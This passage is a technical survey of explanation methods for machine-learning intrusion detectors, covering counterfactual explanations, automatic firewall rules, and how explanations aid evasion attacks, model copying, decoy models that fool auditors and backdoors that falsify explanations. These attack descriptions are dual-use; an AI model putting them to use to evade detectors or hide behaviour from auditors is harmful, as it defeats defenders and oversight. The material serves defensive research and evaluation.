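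Marino, Wickramasinghe and Manic (2018), in *An Adversarial Approach for Explainable AI in Intrusion Detection Systems*, turned an evasion attack into a diagnostic tool. They started from flows that the detector already had wrong, and looked for the smallest change that would make it right:

$$\min_{\hat{x}} \; (\hat{x}-x_0)^\top Q\,(\hat{x}-x_0) \quad \text{such that the detector gives } \hat{x} \text{ the correct label}$$

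Here $x_0$ is the misclassified row, and the matrix $Q$ weights the change to each feature. Every feature must stay between its lowest and highest values in the training data. The difference $x_0 - \hat{x}$ is the explanation.

Marino and colleagues tried this on NSL-KDD with three classes (normal traffic, denial of service and probing). A linear classifier labelled 93.6% of the test flows correctly, and a neural network 95.5%. Normal flows mistaken for denial of service had many connections to the same host, zero duration and few successful logins. Denial-of-service flows that passed as normal had low error rates and more successful logins. Marino and colleagues call the explanations satisfactory because an expert would find the same features suspicious. This is a modest test, since an explanation that sounds reasonable to an expert may still not help anyone fix the classifier.

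The method needs the correct label, so it suits a review after someone has established what happened. The experiment included only ordinary errors, and for a crafted flow the method doesn't recover what the attacker changed. In the first section's example, the attacker lowered each feature by 0.3 to reach (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which scores −0.1. If changes to each feature count equally, the smallest correction raises the features by about 0.043, 0.029 and 0.014. These amounts are proportional to the detector's weights, as they would be for any flow that this detector missed, unless a feature reached its limit. The explanation therefore describes the detector's boundary, which may help an engineer, but not the attack.

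### Comparing an anomaly with a normal reference

An anomaly detector has never seen an attack, so it makes little sense to ask which features look like one. Han, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *DeepAID*, explain instead why a flow isn't normal. (The same group built the traffic-level attack on Kitsune.) Their software searches for a reference, a nearby row that the detector would accept:

$$\min_{x^*} \; \lVert x^*-x^\circ\rVert_2 + \lambda\,\lVert x^*-x^\circ\rVert_0 \quad \text{such that } e(x^*) < t$$

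Here $x^\circ$ is the anomaly, $x^*$ is the reference, $e$ is the reconstruction error and $t$ is the alert threshold. The first term keeps the reference close to the anomaly, and the second counts how many features differ.

The search starts at or near the anomaly and runs for 20 rounds. Each round adjusts the row to bring the reconstruction error below the threshold, then restores all but the most influential feature to their original values. After the last round, the search shows the analyst the actual and reference values of the few features that mattered most across the rounds.

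The first section's autoencoder gave the flow (2, 0) an error of 2, split equally between packets and bytes. If the threshold were 0.5, lowering packets to just under 1 would make the flow normal, so the explanation could include one feature instead of two. But raising bytes to just over 1 would work equally well, so the choice between "too many packets" and "too few bytes" is arbitrary.

On botnet traffic, replacing the ten features in DeepAID's explanation with their reference values made Kitsune classify the anomaly as normal about 92% of the time. With explanations this short, DeepAID did far better than LIME and the other methods tested. The comparison favours DeepAID, however, because its search optimises for almost exactly this result, and because LIME and two other methods explained a classifier trained to imitate Kitsune rather than Kitsune itself.

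In the most convincing result, Han and colleagues used explanations to find and fix a bug in Kitsune. Some false alarms had enormous reconstruction errors, and the explanations listed covariances and correlations of around $10^{28}$, although a correlation can't exceed 1. They read Kitsune's code, found that it approximated these features, and calculated them exactly instead. False alarms fell from 1,556 to 79, while detected attacks fell only from 66,597 to 66,476. A range check on the inputs would have exposed the same bug without the explanations.

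### Storing analysts' verdicts

DeepAID also has an add-on that reuses analysts' judgements. It sorts each difference from the reference into one of 20 intervals, so an explanation becomes a short ordered list, such as "packet count far too high, packet size slightly too low". When an analyst labels an explanation "port scan", the add-on stores the list and label as a rule. It compares later explanations with the stored lists by their items and order, and reports how well each label matches. Analysts can read and edit these rules more easily than a neural network's parameters.

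Han and colleagues used dataset labels in place of analysts, with 200 examples of each attack class. With five classes and 15 features per explanation, the add-on had an F1 score of 0.97 on new flows, compared with 0.74 for a random forest and 0.84 for a neural network trained on the same number of examples. With ten classes, the scores were 0.87, 0.78 and 0.81.

In another test, they labelled ten false alarms as normal, and Kitsune's false-alarm rate fell from about 8% to almost zero with five-feature explanations. Ten labels can have that effect only if most of the false alarms resemble one another, which is more likely in the repetitive benchmark traffic that Flood and colleagues described than on a live network. The labels in this test were also all correct. If an analyst mistook a disguised intrusion for a backup job and labelled it normal, the add-on would dismiss the next similar intrusion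 too.

The detection rate for an attack type missing from the stored rules rose from 28% to at least 98%. An add-on that received only Kitsune's alerts couldn't find attacks that Kitsune missed, so the test must also have included explanations of flows that Kitsune didn't flag. Deploying the add-on this way would mean running the search on all traffic.

Han and colleagues tested the explanations against crafted inputs, slightly altering an anomaly's features so that the search would end at a different reference. They measured the overlap between the features listed before and after the attack (the number on both lists divided by the number on either). The overlap stayed above 0.91 for changes of size 0.2, and starting the search from a slightly randomised point removed most of the remaining effect. But the attack approximated the 20-round search with a single gradient step, so a closer approximation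 might do more damage. They name several attacks that they didn't test, including poisoning the detector and steering the search towards a false reference. The tests also didn't cover the stored verdicts.

### Choosing when and how to retrain

Shifts in explanations can indicate that a detector needs retraining. An operator could compare this month's average SHAP values with last month's. In the three-feature detector, with a fixed reference, a 0.4 rise in a feature's mean moves its average SHAP value by 0.6 for outbound bytes but only 0.2 for duration, so the changes that affect the score most stand out. The comparison can't show whether a change is harmless. An intruder who slowly increases outbound traffic could cause the same shift as a new backup program, and retraining on the intruder's traffic as normal would complete a poisoning attack.

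Han and colleagues used explanations to choose the data for retraining. They trained Kitsune on benign traffic from CIC-IDS2017 and ran it on a different network, where it raised more than 2,000 false alarms. Retraining on the 30% of candidate false alarms whose explanations least resembled the stored rules removed more errors than retraining on a random 60%. The experiment tested ordinary change between networks and included no adversarially crafted flows.

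*How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) used crafted inputs, but for malware instead of network traffic. The researchers altered only what could realistically differ in a report of a program's behaviour, to distinguish essential features from those incidental to the dataset. Over 15 rounds of adversarial training, they tracked which parts of the report appeared in the explanations. The commands that the program executed became steadily more important. A similar check on an IDS could show whether retraining had reduced its reliance on shortcuts such as timestamps.

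### From an explanation to a firewall rule

Correcting the detector takes time, and operators may want to stop an attack sooner. *Investigating Feature Attribution for 5G Network Intrusion Detection* (Uccello and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2025) argues that 5G networks in critical uses need verdicts reliable enough to act on. Explanations must also be in terms that operators can use. An ordinary firewall, for example, cannot match "covariance of packet sizes over one second". *Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) tries to express explanations in terms that fit analysts' domain knowledge.

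*xNIDS* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2023) goes further and generates the rules automatically. Detectors such as Kitsune score a packet partly by the packets before it, so xNIDS searches for a short stretch of recent traffic that reproduces nearly the same score. It creates variants of that traffic, with more weight on recent packets, and fits a linear model to the detector's outputs. The fitting keeps or drops related features, such as TCP and its flags, together.

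xNIDS then decides how widely the rule should apply by counting packets that share an address, a port or a protocol. If the largest count is for a port or protocol, many machines are probably involved, and the rule covers several hosts. Otherwise it covers one host if the important features include several protocols or ports, and one flow if they don't. The operator can exempt critical services and choose among three strategies. The passive strategy blocks only flows, the aggressive one blocks whole hosts, and the assertive one follows the scope that xNIDS selected. The software translates the result into commands for four common defence tools.

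On average, the passive strategy blocked 74% of malicious traffic and 0.3% of benign traffic. The assertive strategy blocked 96% of malicious traffic and 1.5% of benign traffic. The aggressive strategy blocked 97% of malicious traffic but also much more benign traffic, because infected machines send both. If the assertive strategy blocked benign traffic at the same rate on the first section's network, which has a million flows a day, it would block about 15,000 benign flows daily.

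Wei and colleagues then used the explanations to sort false alarms by cause. Before this work, the rules had blocked 216,358 of the 219,003 benign samples that the detectors wrongly flagged. The largest group, with 137,583 false alarms, was harmless traffic from infected machines. After the researchers narrowed the rule to the packets that open TCP connections, the detector still flagged all of this traffic, but the rule blocked none of it. For the other two groups, retraining on additional data reduced wrongly blocked traffic by 65% and 97%, though the researchers did not compare this with retraining that ignored the explanations. After these changes, the passive and assertive strategies blocked less than 0.04% of benign traffic, or under 400 flows a day on the same network.

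More than 90% of the explanations took less than 0.6 seconds, and generating a rule took about 0.025 seconds more. This is quick enough for many attacks, but the signalling storm in Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' test network blocked the base station in 0.16 seconds.

Wei and colleagues' only test of xNIDS with crafted inputs used 600 samples of three types, made with Han and colleagues' traffic-level method. The three types evaded detection 33%, 49% and 53% of the time, or about 270 samples in total. Wei and colleagues conclude that xNIDS is relatively robust, but these rates measure the detectors, since xNIDS only makes rules for flows that raise an alert. The paper doesn't report whether the rules for the roughly 330 detected samples blocked the right traffic.

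### Blocking rules from counterfactuals

Galwaduge and Samarabandu (2025), in *Tabular Diffusion Based Actionable Counterfactual Explanations for Network Intrusion Detection*, derive rules from many counterfactuals. To generate a counterfactual, they add random noise to an attack's feature row, then remove it in small steps with a neural network trained to restore realistic rows. At each step, a gradient moves the row towards a benign label while limiting its distance from the original. Repeating the process gives several counterfactuals for the same attack. A faster version uses 250 steps instead of 2,500.

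They tested the faster version on 1,000 attack flows from each of three datasets:

| Dataset | Attacks with a valid counterfactual | Features changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 100% | 17.9 of 34 | 0.92 |
| CIC-DDoS-2019 | 99% | 16.3 of 32 | 1.65 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 100% | 30.7 of 49 | 0.54 |

These counterfactuals change half of the features or more, although the abstract calls them minimal. On CIC-IDS-2017, the older method DiCE changed only 3.6 features and always succeeded, though it took 36 seconds. The method of Wachter and colleagues never produced a valid counterfactual on any dataset, which is odd because evasion attacks use a similar search and often succeed against neural networks. The failure may come from the settings.

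Two of the five counterfactuals that the paper lists for one attack flow are impossible, because they have a single outgoing packet and a largest outgoing packet of zero bytes, but a total of 77,926 outgoing bytes. The statistical measure of plausibility doesn't check whether feature values are consistent with each other.

Galwaduge and Samarabandu derive rules by training a decision tree to separate attack rows from their counterfactuals and reading off its thresholds. One rule for a flood that uses the directory protocol LDAP requires a protocol number between 4 and 11 and at least one acknowledgement flag, which in ordinary traffic means TCP. LDAP floods normally use UDP, which is protocol number 17, so the rule probably describes benign traffic rather than the attack. An operator who blocked everything it matched could cut off most web traffic. Galwaduge and Samarabandu claim in their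 abstract that the rules filter effectively, but in their discussion they leave that evaluation for future work. The counterfactuals are generated, so the tree's accuracy wouldn't show how much real benign traffic a rule would block.

An invented rule illustrates the danger. In the three-feature example, the malicious flow at (1.2, 0.8, 0.4) would raise no alert if its outbound bytes were below about 0.67 and nothing else changed. An operator might turn this counterfactual into a rule:

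> Drop every flow with outbound bytes above 0.67.

The rule stops the theft, but it also stops an employee's overnight cloud backup at (1.2, −0.8, 0.8), which sends the same number of bytes more slowly. The detector scores the backup at −0.6, so it wouldn't have raised an alert. If outbound bytes followed a normal distribution, the rule would drop a quarter of all flows. The counterfactual was correct only for a flow with the theft's packet rate and duration, and the rule left those conditions out. Limiting the rule to the infected laptop for an hour would let everyone else's backups through, but the intruder could still split the files into smaller transfers.

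### What a mistaken response costs

At five minutes each, the 1,000 false alerts a day in the first section's example would take analysts about 83 hours to check. Relabelling flows automatically, as Güvenç Paltun and colleagues' system does, takes less of their time at first, but mistakes are harder to notice. A flow relabelled "benign" disappears from the queue, and any wrong label may enter the next training set. A mistaken block interrupts someone's work until the rule expires or an operator removes it.

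Let $p$ be the probability that a flagged flow is malicious, $H$ the harm that blocking it would prevent, and $C$ the cost of blocking a harmless flow. Blocking is worthwhile on average only if

$$pH > (1-p)\,C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{H}{C} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

With 99 true alerts and 1,000 false ones, blocking every alert does more good than harm only if a correct block prevents more than ten times the harm a wrong block causes. For the SHAP autoencoder in the previous section, where one flag in 451 was real, it must prevent more than 450 times as much. The actual ratio varies by machine, because wrongly blocking a printer does much less harm than wrongly blocking a hospital's records server.

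| Response | Study | Test with crafted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Explained alert | DeepAID | Whether the explanation changes, with directly edited features |
| Relabelled flow | Güvenç Paltun and colleagues | Whether relabelling corrects the error, with directly edited features |
| Automatic block | xNIDS | Whether the traffic evades the detector, but not whether the rule is right |
| Counterfactual rule | Galwaduge and Samarabandu | None |

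Automatic blocking also gives attackers something new to exploit. An attacker who sends malicious-looking packets with the forged address of a company's mail server may cause the IDS to block that server. The exemptions in xNIDS would prevent this for any service the operator has listed. Expiry times limit the damage to other services, but xNIDS's example rule for a scanning host blocks the host for as long as possible. Operators who use such rules need to store the explanation with each one, so that whoever is responsible for the block can find out why a machine lost its connection and reconnect it.

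## Experiments that turn explanations against the defender

Explanations create three separate threats. An intruder can use them to learn which features to change to evade the detector. An attacker can falsify them, so that an analyst or auditor reads a wrong reason for a decision. They can also leak information about the detector or its training traffic. An intruder who only sends packets can attempt evasion, but falsifying explanations usually requires a role in building or supplying the model.

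### Using explanations to evade a detector

Transfer attacks need no access to the target, but their success varies widely. On botnet traffic from the Kitsune dataset, an older attack evaded a simple neural network 90% of the time but never evaded a random forest. Zhang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable and Transferable Adversarial Attack for ML-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, tried to explain the difference and built an attack, ETA, that transfers more evenly. The attacker trains a substitute that combines several kinds of model, then measures each feature's importance and how sharply the output changes when the feature changes a little. The importance calculation uses the same branch of game theory as the Shapley value. The researchers call features that score high on both measures "non-robust", and argue that an adversarial example transfers when two models rely on the same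 non-robust features.

ETA evaded detection about 70% of the time on average, about 30% better than the competing attacks. The targets included neural networks, tree models and two anomaly detectors. On the botnet traffic, ETA's success rate ranged from 57% to 86%. When Zhang and colleagues removed the non-robust features from a detector, the attack almost always failed, partly because ETA concentrates on those features and had few left to change. A more informative finding is that a detector trained only on non-robust features was still highly accurate. This agrees with Flood and colleagues' evidence that high accuracy on these datasets can come from shortcuts.

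With 1% of the original training set, ETA still succeeded at least 90% of the time against five detectors. This is weaker evidence against the sceptics' objection that attackers lack training data than it first seems, because the 1% was a random sample of the target's own data, which an outsider could hardly obtain. Benchmark recordings also contain so many near-copies that a small sample may include most of what there is to learn. Attackers who knew only a tenth of the features succeeded between 35% and 66% of the time. In all these tests the attacker explained the substitute, so the attacks did not use the defender's own explanations.

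In *XAI-driven black-box adversarial attacks on network intrusion detectors* (2025), Okada, Jmila and colleagues changed real packets. They trained neural network detectors on CIC-IDS2017 and ToN-IoT, adapted them to a small virtual network, and attacked a server there by guessing passwords and by submitting malicious input to a web page. For each combination of detector and attack, they used SHAP to find one influential feature that the sender could change without breaking the attack. The altered traffic evaded detection 96% of the time in one case and every time in the other three, and the attacks still worked.

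This is good evidence that the detectors were fragile, but it doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because Okada and colleagues ran no comparison without them. Their method also needs the detector's scores, which they accept real attackers often lack. elShehaby and Matrawy argued that an outsider can't see an IDS's output.

Mangiacapre, Nascita and colleagues (2026), in *When Explanations Help Attackers*, did run a comparison. Their detector reads the headers of a connection's first ten packets. Changing one feature that SHAP had ranked highest evaded it for 94 of 100 malicious flows. Changing up to three randomly chosen features, one at a time, evaded it for 54 of 100. If each random attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

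$$1-(1-p)^3 = 0.54 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.23$$

and eleven random attempts would reach 94% as well. On this estimate the explanation saves about ten attempts per flow. That matters to an intruder who risks discovery with each attempt, but much less to one who can experiment on a private copy.

The decisive feature was the time-to-live value of the fourth packet, which was usually 128 in benign traffic and never 128 in malicious flows. Flood and colleagues had exploited the same feature in UNSW-NB15 without computing any explanation. SHAP may therefore have helped the attacker mainly by revealing a flaw in the dataset. A defender who ran the same analysis first could have removed the feature.

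Explanations add less to an attack that is already strong. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability*, looked for a universal perturbation, a single change that disguises many different flows. They attacked a detector trained by reinforcement learning, with full knowledge of it. The attack edited feature rows, with rules to keep related features consistent. Without explanations, it made the detector miss 72% of malicious flows at a medium perturbation budget. Adding explanations from integrated gradients improved the attack by about 10% at the smallest budgets and by 5% or less in the middle of the range. The procedure keeps whichever version, explanation-guided or plain, does better on the training data, so part of the gain may come from having two attempts.

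### Models that treat explanation queries differently

LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs, and many of these are rows that no real connection could produce. Slack and colleagues showed in 2020 that a dishonest supplier can exploit this. The supplier's model first checks whether an input looks real, and then uses one of two rules:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{hidden}}(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ f_{\text{decoy}}(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

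The model applies the hidden rule to real cases but the decoy to most of the explainer's queries, so the explanation mainly describes the decoy. Slack and colleagues used tabular data on criminal justice and credit, where the hidden rule discriminated by race or sex and the explanations often pointed to harmless features. Noppel and Wressnegger (2024), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments*, class this as fairwashing, which means making a biased model look fair.

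The same trick could hide a bad rule in an intrusion detector. Suppose a detector scores every flow from one country 1 and every other flow 0, and that packets and bytes are always both high or both low in real traffic. Take a flow from that country with high packets and bytes, and a reference flow from elsewhere with both low. SHAP reveals the three features in all six possible orders, leaving unrevealed features at their reference values. Without the trick, country gets a SHAP value of 1 and the other two get 0.

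If the supplier now adds a decoy that ignores country whenever packets and bytes disagree, the SHAP value of country falls to 4/6, or 0.67. This is because country comes second, after either packets or bytes, in two of the six orders. The row is then artificial, so the decoy produces the output and revealing the country doesn't change it. With 20 such linked pairs instead of one, almost every mixed row is artificial and the value falls to about 0.05, even though country still determines the label of every real flow.

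Flow features have many such links, so the trick may work well on them. An auditor could counter this decoy by querying only rows that real traffic can produce, but such rows are much harder to find for 41 features than for three.

Suppliers may not need a decoy. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that explanations are ambiguous enough for a supplier to choose ones that nobody can contest. In the first section's three-feature example, changing the reference alone moved outbound bytes from first place to second.

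### Backdoors that change the label and the explanation

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone trains into a model. Inputs that contain a particular pattern, the trigger, get the label the attacker wants, and all others get their usual labels. Noppel, Peter and Wressnegger (2022), in *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning*, extended this to the explanation. They retrained a working model on clean and triggered inputs with a combined loss:

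$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\, d\big(h(x;\theta),\, r_x\big)$$

$h(x;\theta)$ is the model's explanation, $r_x$ is the explanation the attacker wants, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\lambda$ sets how much the explanation counts. For clean inputs, $r_x$ is the original model's explanation, so ordinary tests reveal little. For triggered inputs, the attacker can choose a "red herring", which points to irrelevant features, or a "full disguise", which repeats the explanation the original model would have given.

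These attacks worked on images against three families of explanation methods. The full disguise also defeated defences that use explanations to find backdoors. In a test on Android malware, the altered classifier labelled malicious programs benign and highlighted their benign features. Noppel and colleagues consider a full disguise useless for malware, because a benign label alongside malicious features would look suspicious. The same reasoning should apply to network flows, although the experiments did not include any. The experiments also assumed the attacker controlled the training, which is more plausible when a company buys a ready-made detector than when it trains its own.

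With exact SHAP values, an attacker could not fully disguise the trigger's effect, because the SHAP values and the base value must add up to the score. If the trigger lowers a flow's score from 0.8 to −0.1 and the base value stays the same, the SHAP values must fall by 0.9 in total. But the attacker could still keep their proportions the same, and an analyst who looked only at the feature ranking would not notice the change.

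### What explanations leak

*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies that used explanations to extract confidential information. Thirteen copied a model, nine inferred whether a particular record was in the training data, and four reconstructed private inputs; one study is counted in two of these groups.

An attacker can copy the three-feature detector from a single explanation. One flow's features and SHAP values give the weights, and the base value gives the remaining parameter. Using scores alone would take four queries, or 41 for a linear detector with 40 features. Explanations can also greatly reduce the number of queries needed to copy a neural network. In one study that Oksuz and colleagues describe, 10 queries that returned gradients produced a copy with 95% accuracy on handwritten digits, about as good as a copy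 made from 1,000 queries that returned only labels. An attacker could use a copied intrusion detector as a very good substitute for the original when preparing a transfer attack.

The other two kinds of leak concern the traffic. An IDS learns from an organisation's connections, so an attack on its training data might reveal that a certain machine contacted a certain kind of service. Some reconstruction attacks start from an explanation prepared for someone else and later shared or stolen. An archive of SHAP values kept for auditors may therefore need the same protection as the traffic records it describes.

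Most of the attacks on models that Oksuz and colleagues list used images or ordinary tables, although one used counterfactuals to copy a model trained on security data. Some would also be easy to notice on a live network. One attack that used explanations needed 2.5 million queries to copy an image classifier with 81% accuracy, while the comparable attack without explanations needed 20 million. Oksuz and colleagues point out that many studies also changed the attack method when they added explanations. In a fair comparison, the attacker has the same queries and background knowledge with and without the explanation.

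### A test for defences that check explanations

An attacker who knows that a defender checks SHAP values can try to make them look normal. Noppel and Wressnegger call an attack explanation-preserving if it changes the label but keeps the explanation close to the original. To evade an IDS, the attributions only have to look normal enough for the defence to accept them. An adaptive test can therefore search for traffic that minimises

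$$\min_T \;\max\big(0,\, f(x') - t\big) + \lambda \max\big(0,\, A(x') - \tau\big), \qquad x' = \varphi(T(z))$$

where $T$ ranges over changes to the original traffic $z$ that keep the packets valid and the attack working, and $\varphi$ extracts the features. The first term penalises a score $f(x')$ above the alert threshold $t$, which would mean a malicious label. The second penalises attributions whose abnormality $A(x')$ exceeds the defence's limit $\tau$. The total is zero only if the flow avoids both kinds of alarm.

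A failed search proves little unless the tester has tried hard to make it succeed. The search may reach a benign label with an abnormal explanation if $\lambda$ is too small, or keep the explanation normal without changing the label if $\lambda$ is too large. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, defeated ten detection methods and found that the most obvious loss often made a defence look far stronger than it was. SHAP software may also provide no useful gradient, so the tester should try gradient-free searches too.

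The detection rates in the earlier section on changed explanations come from easier tests. Güvenç Paltun, Sharma, Maseno and their colleagues used standard attacks that pursue only a wrong label. Bhusal and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about their defence, but they reported the sharp fall in AUC on photographs. The attacks in DeepAID's experiments were meant to distort the explanation of an anomaly the detector had already caught, rather than to evade detection. None of these results shows how well a SHAP check would resist packets crafted to satisfy both terms.

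For a simple detector, the test can be trivial. In the three-feature example, the flow that FGSM produced already has a benign label and SHAP values within their permitted ranges, so its total is zero even though the attack was not designed to evade the defence.

### The failure of "Attacks Meet Interpretability"

One prominent defence of this kind is AmI, a method for face recognition proposed by Tao, Ma and colleagues (2018) in *Attacks Meet Interpretability*. AmI finds the neurons that respond to features people understand, such as eyes and noses. It then makes a copy of the network that strengthens those neurons and weakens the others, and rejects a picture if the two networks disagree about who is in it. The reported detection rates were between 85% and 98%, and a leading conference selected the paper as one of its highlights.

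In *Is AmI (Attacks Meet Interpretability) Robust to Adversarial Examples?*, Carlini (2019) concluded that AmI is not robust. Carlini crafted examples that fooled the original network with high confidence, repeating the process until the copy happened to make the same mistake. The attack always succeeded, after a median of 25 attempts. AmI detected none of the resulting examples, yet it raised false alarms on 9.9% of clean images. The attack did not use the joint objective above, and Carlini expected an attack aimed at the defence to be more efficient.

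Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, later reran AmI and found that its results depended on one poorly documented setting. With the default value, it detected between 19% and 66% of the attacks in the original tests. Ma and Ye could match the published rates only by using five different values for six attacks. They also ran code based on Carlini's with the default setting and with a lower one:

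| Original network | AmI | Default setting | Lower setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Accepts | 4,241 | 437 |
| Correct | Flags | 10 | 4,948 |
| Fooled | Flags | 10 | 1,320 |
| Fooled | Accepts | 3 | 0 |

Ma and Ye emphasise that the lower setting caught the three examples that had slipped through, but it did so by flagging nearly everything, including 92% of the inputs that the original network had classified correctly. The three examples had also beaten the default setting, and the test included no new attack designed for the lower one. A SHAP check on network traffic could fail in the same way if its designers tuned the threshold on the attacks in their own test.

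### Limiting access and combining explainers

The simplest response is to keep explanations away from attackers. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK: Explainable Machine Learning for Computer Security Applications*, note that analysts and adversaries use explanations in much the same way but with opposite intentions, and that some security research doesn't separate the two groups. Limiting access would stop an outsider from reading the weights in a SHAP report, but it wouldn't stop ETA, whose attacker needs only a substitute model. Oksuz and colleagues found privacy attacks that still work after the operator switches off the explanation output, because the attacker derives explanations from the model's predictions. Secrecy would also help a dishonest supplier deceive auditors by reducing their access.

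Defenders can also combine several explanation methods. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) describes an image experiment in which an attacker falsified one kind of explanation but had less effect on the average of three others. The attacker had targeted only one method, however, and an attacker who knew about the others could target them all. Adding LIME to SHAP would also help little against Slack and colleagues' decoy, because both methods query the model with artificial inputs. The methods can disagree about unmanipulated flows too, so disagreement alone is weak evidence of an attack.

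### Conditions for robust explanations

A more ambitious reply is to prove that explanations can't change much. Noppel and Wressnegger organise the possible guarantees by which pairs of inputs they cover and how far the explanations may differ. A typical one covers nearby inputs with the same label:

$$d_X(x,\tilde{x}) \le \delta \;\text{ and }\; F(x)=F(\tilde{x}) \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; d_E\big(h(x),h(\tilde{x})\big) \le \epsilon$$

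Here $F$ gives the label, $h$ gives the explanation, $d_X$ measures the distance between inputs, and $d_E$ measures the distance between explanations. The full definition ignores differences in overall scale. This guarantee would protect an analyst from an intruder who alters a flow to falsify the reasons for an alert. It wouldn't apply to a successful evasion attack, which changes the label.

Dropping the condition on labels doesn't solve that problem. In the three-feature detector, changing each feature by at most 0.3 moves any SHAP value by at most 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. The explanations are therefore very stable, yet changing the features by that much removes the alert. The stability even helps the intruder, because a defence that looks for shifts in SHAP values has only a small shift to detect. Noppel and Wressnegger observe that guarantees against attackers with different aims can conflict,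 and this appears to be such a case.

One way to extend a guarantee from nearby inputs to distant ones is to connect them through intermediate points, each close to the next. This doesn't always work for network data, because there are no intermediate points between a TCP flow and a UDP flow. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that two of their results may not hold for features without intermediate values. Making the detector more robust through adversarial training may not help either. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that such training often makes image classifiers easier to interpret, but can make explanations less faithful for other kinds of data.

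## Audits of whether explanations are faithful and repeatable

An explanation can be wrong even without tampering, so auditors also run explanation methods on detectors that have not been manipulated and score the explanations across many network flows.

### What auditors measure

| Property | Typical calculation |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Change the features that the explanation ranks highest and see how much the detector's output changes |
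| Repeatability | Explain the same flow several times and compare the top features |
| Agreement | Compare the feature rankings that two methods give |
| Sparsity | Count the features whose contribution is close to zero |
| Cost | Time each explanation |

Arreche and Abdallah (2025) use a similar list in *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security*. Their list also covers completeness, meaning that the method can explain every flow, and resistance to deliberate falsification. An earlier evaluation, E-XAI, applied the same measures to SHAP and LIME, using seven kinds of model and three intrusion datasets.

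Suppose LIME explains one flow twice. The first run's top three features are outbound bytes, packets per second and duration. The second run's are outbound bytes, packets per second and TCP window size. The two lists share two features and contain four different ones in total, so their Jaccard overlap is 2/4, or 0.5. Some auditors divide by the length of one list instead, which gives 2/3. If two lists of equal length share a fraction $s$ of their features, the Jaccard overlap is

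$$J = \frac{s}{2-s}$$

A method that always lists the same three features has perfect repeatability and explains nothing, so faithfulness matters more. It is also harder to measure. The E-XAI approach removes the top features, trains the detector again and checks whether its accuracy falls. Tolay (2026), in *Beyond Detection Accuracy*, describes a case where this would mislead. An XGBoost detector (a boosted-tree model) trained on CICIoT2023 relied most heavily on a feature called Number, by the model's own importance measure. When Tolay removed Number and retrained the detector, its F1 score changed by less than 0.0001, because other features carried the same information. An explanation that ranked Number first would have described the original detector correctly and failed the test. (Number had a median of 10 in benign traffic and 100 in attacks. Values that round may reflect how someone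 set up the recording.)

An auditor can avoid retraining the detector by overwriting a feature's value, usually with the feature's average, but the resulting row may describe traffic that cannot exist.

### Queries about impossible traffic

LIME and SHAP often query the detector with impossible rows, such as a UDP flow with 0.3 TCP flags or a flow whose mean packet size is larger than its maximum. Such rows never appear in the detector's training data, so its scores for them are more or less arbitrary. El-Mahmoud and colleagues call an explanation method "domain-blind" if those scores can change its result.

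They prove a theorem about explanation methods that avoid the problem by querying only rows that obey the protocol rules. If two detectors give the same reply to every such query, and the method uses the same random numbers for both, it produces the same explanation for both. The proof proceeds one query at a time. Identical replies so far lead to the same next query, which again gets the same reply from both detectors. Conversely, if the reply to even one impossible query can change the explanation, two detectors that agree on all valid traffic may get different explanations. A dishonest supplier's decoy model exploits this possibility.

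The replies must match in full, including gradients if the method uses them. For example, a detector that ignores the TCP flag count and an otherwise identical one that adds it to the score give the same score on every real UDP flow, because the count is always zero there. But the gradient of the score with respect to the count is 0 for the first detector and 1 for the second.

The theorem guarantees that explanations are consistent, but a consistent explanation can still be poor. The guarantee also weakens quickly if a method makes impossible queries. El-Mahmoud and colleagues show that the chance of two different explanations is at most the chance that a run contains at least one impossible query. If one query in a thousand is impossible and a run makes 1,000 independent queries, that upper limit is 63%. They did not count the impossible queries in their own experiments.

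For each variant, their protocol-aware version of LIME draws a protocol from the training data, takes the discrete features from real flows with that protocol, and adds noise to the other features. It then repairs the row by putting the smallest, mean and largest packet sizes back in order, setting TCP flags to zero for non-TCP flows, and recalculating features that depend on others. They apply the same repair to one form of SHAP, but the faster forms for trees and neural networks get only a new set of benign reference flows.

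The other two methods are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input and traces the differences back to the features. The protocol-aware versions use a real flow near the detector's decision boundary as the reference instead of a row of zeros. This doesn't guarantee that every query is valid, and even a row that obeys all the rules may be one that no real connection would produce. El-Mahmoud and colleagues leave checking for such rows to a separate test, which they have not yet run.

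### What changed when LIME followed the rules

El-Mahmoud and colleagues compared the two versions of LIME on four datasets and three classifiers (a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost). The table shows repeatability as the Jaccard overlap averaged over the three classifiers, and faithfulness for the neural network only.

| Dataset | Repeatability, ordinary | Repeatability, protocol-aware | Faithfulness, ordinary | Faithfulness, protocol-aware |
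|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 0.18 | 0.63 | −0.05 | 0.20 |
| CIC-IDS-2017 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 | −0.05 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 0.49 | −0.30 |

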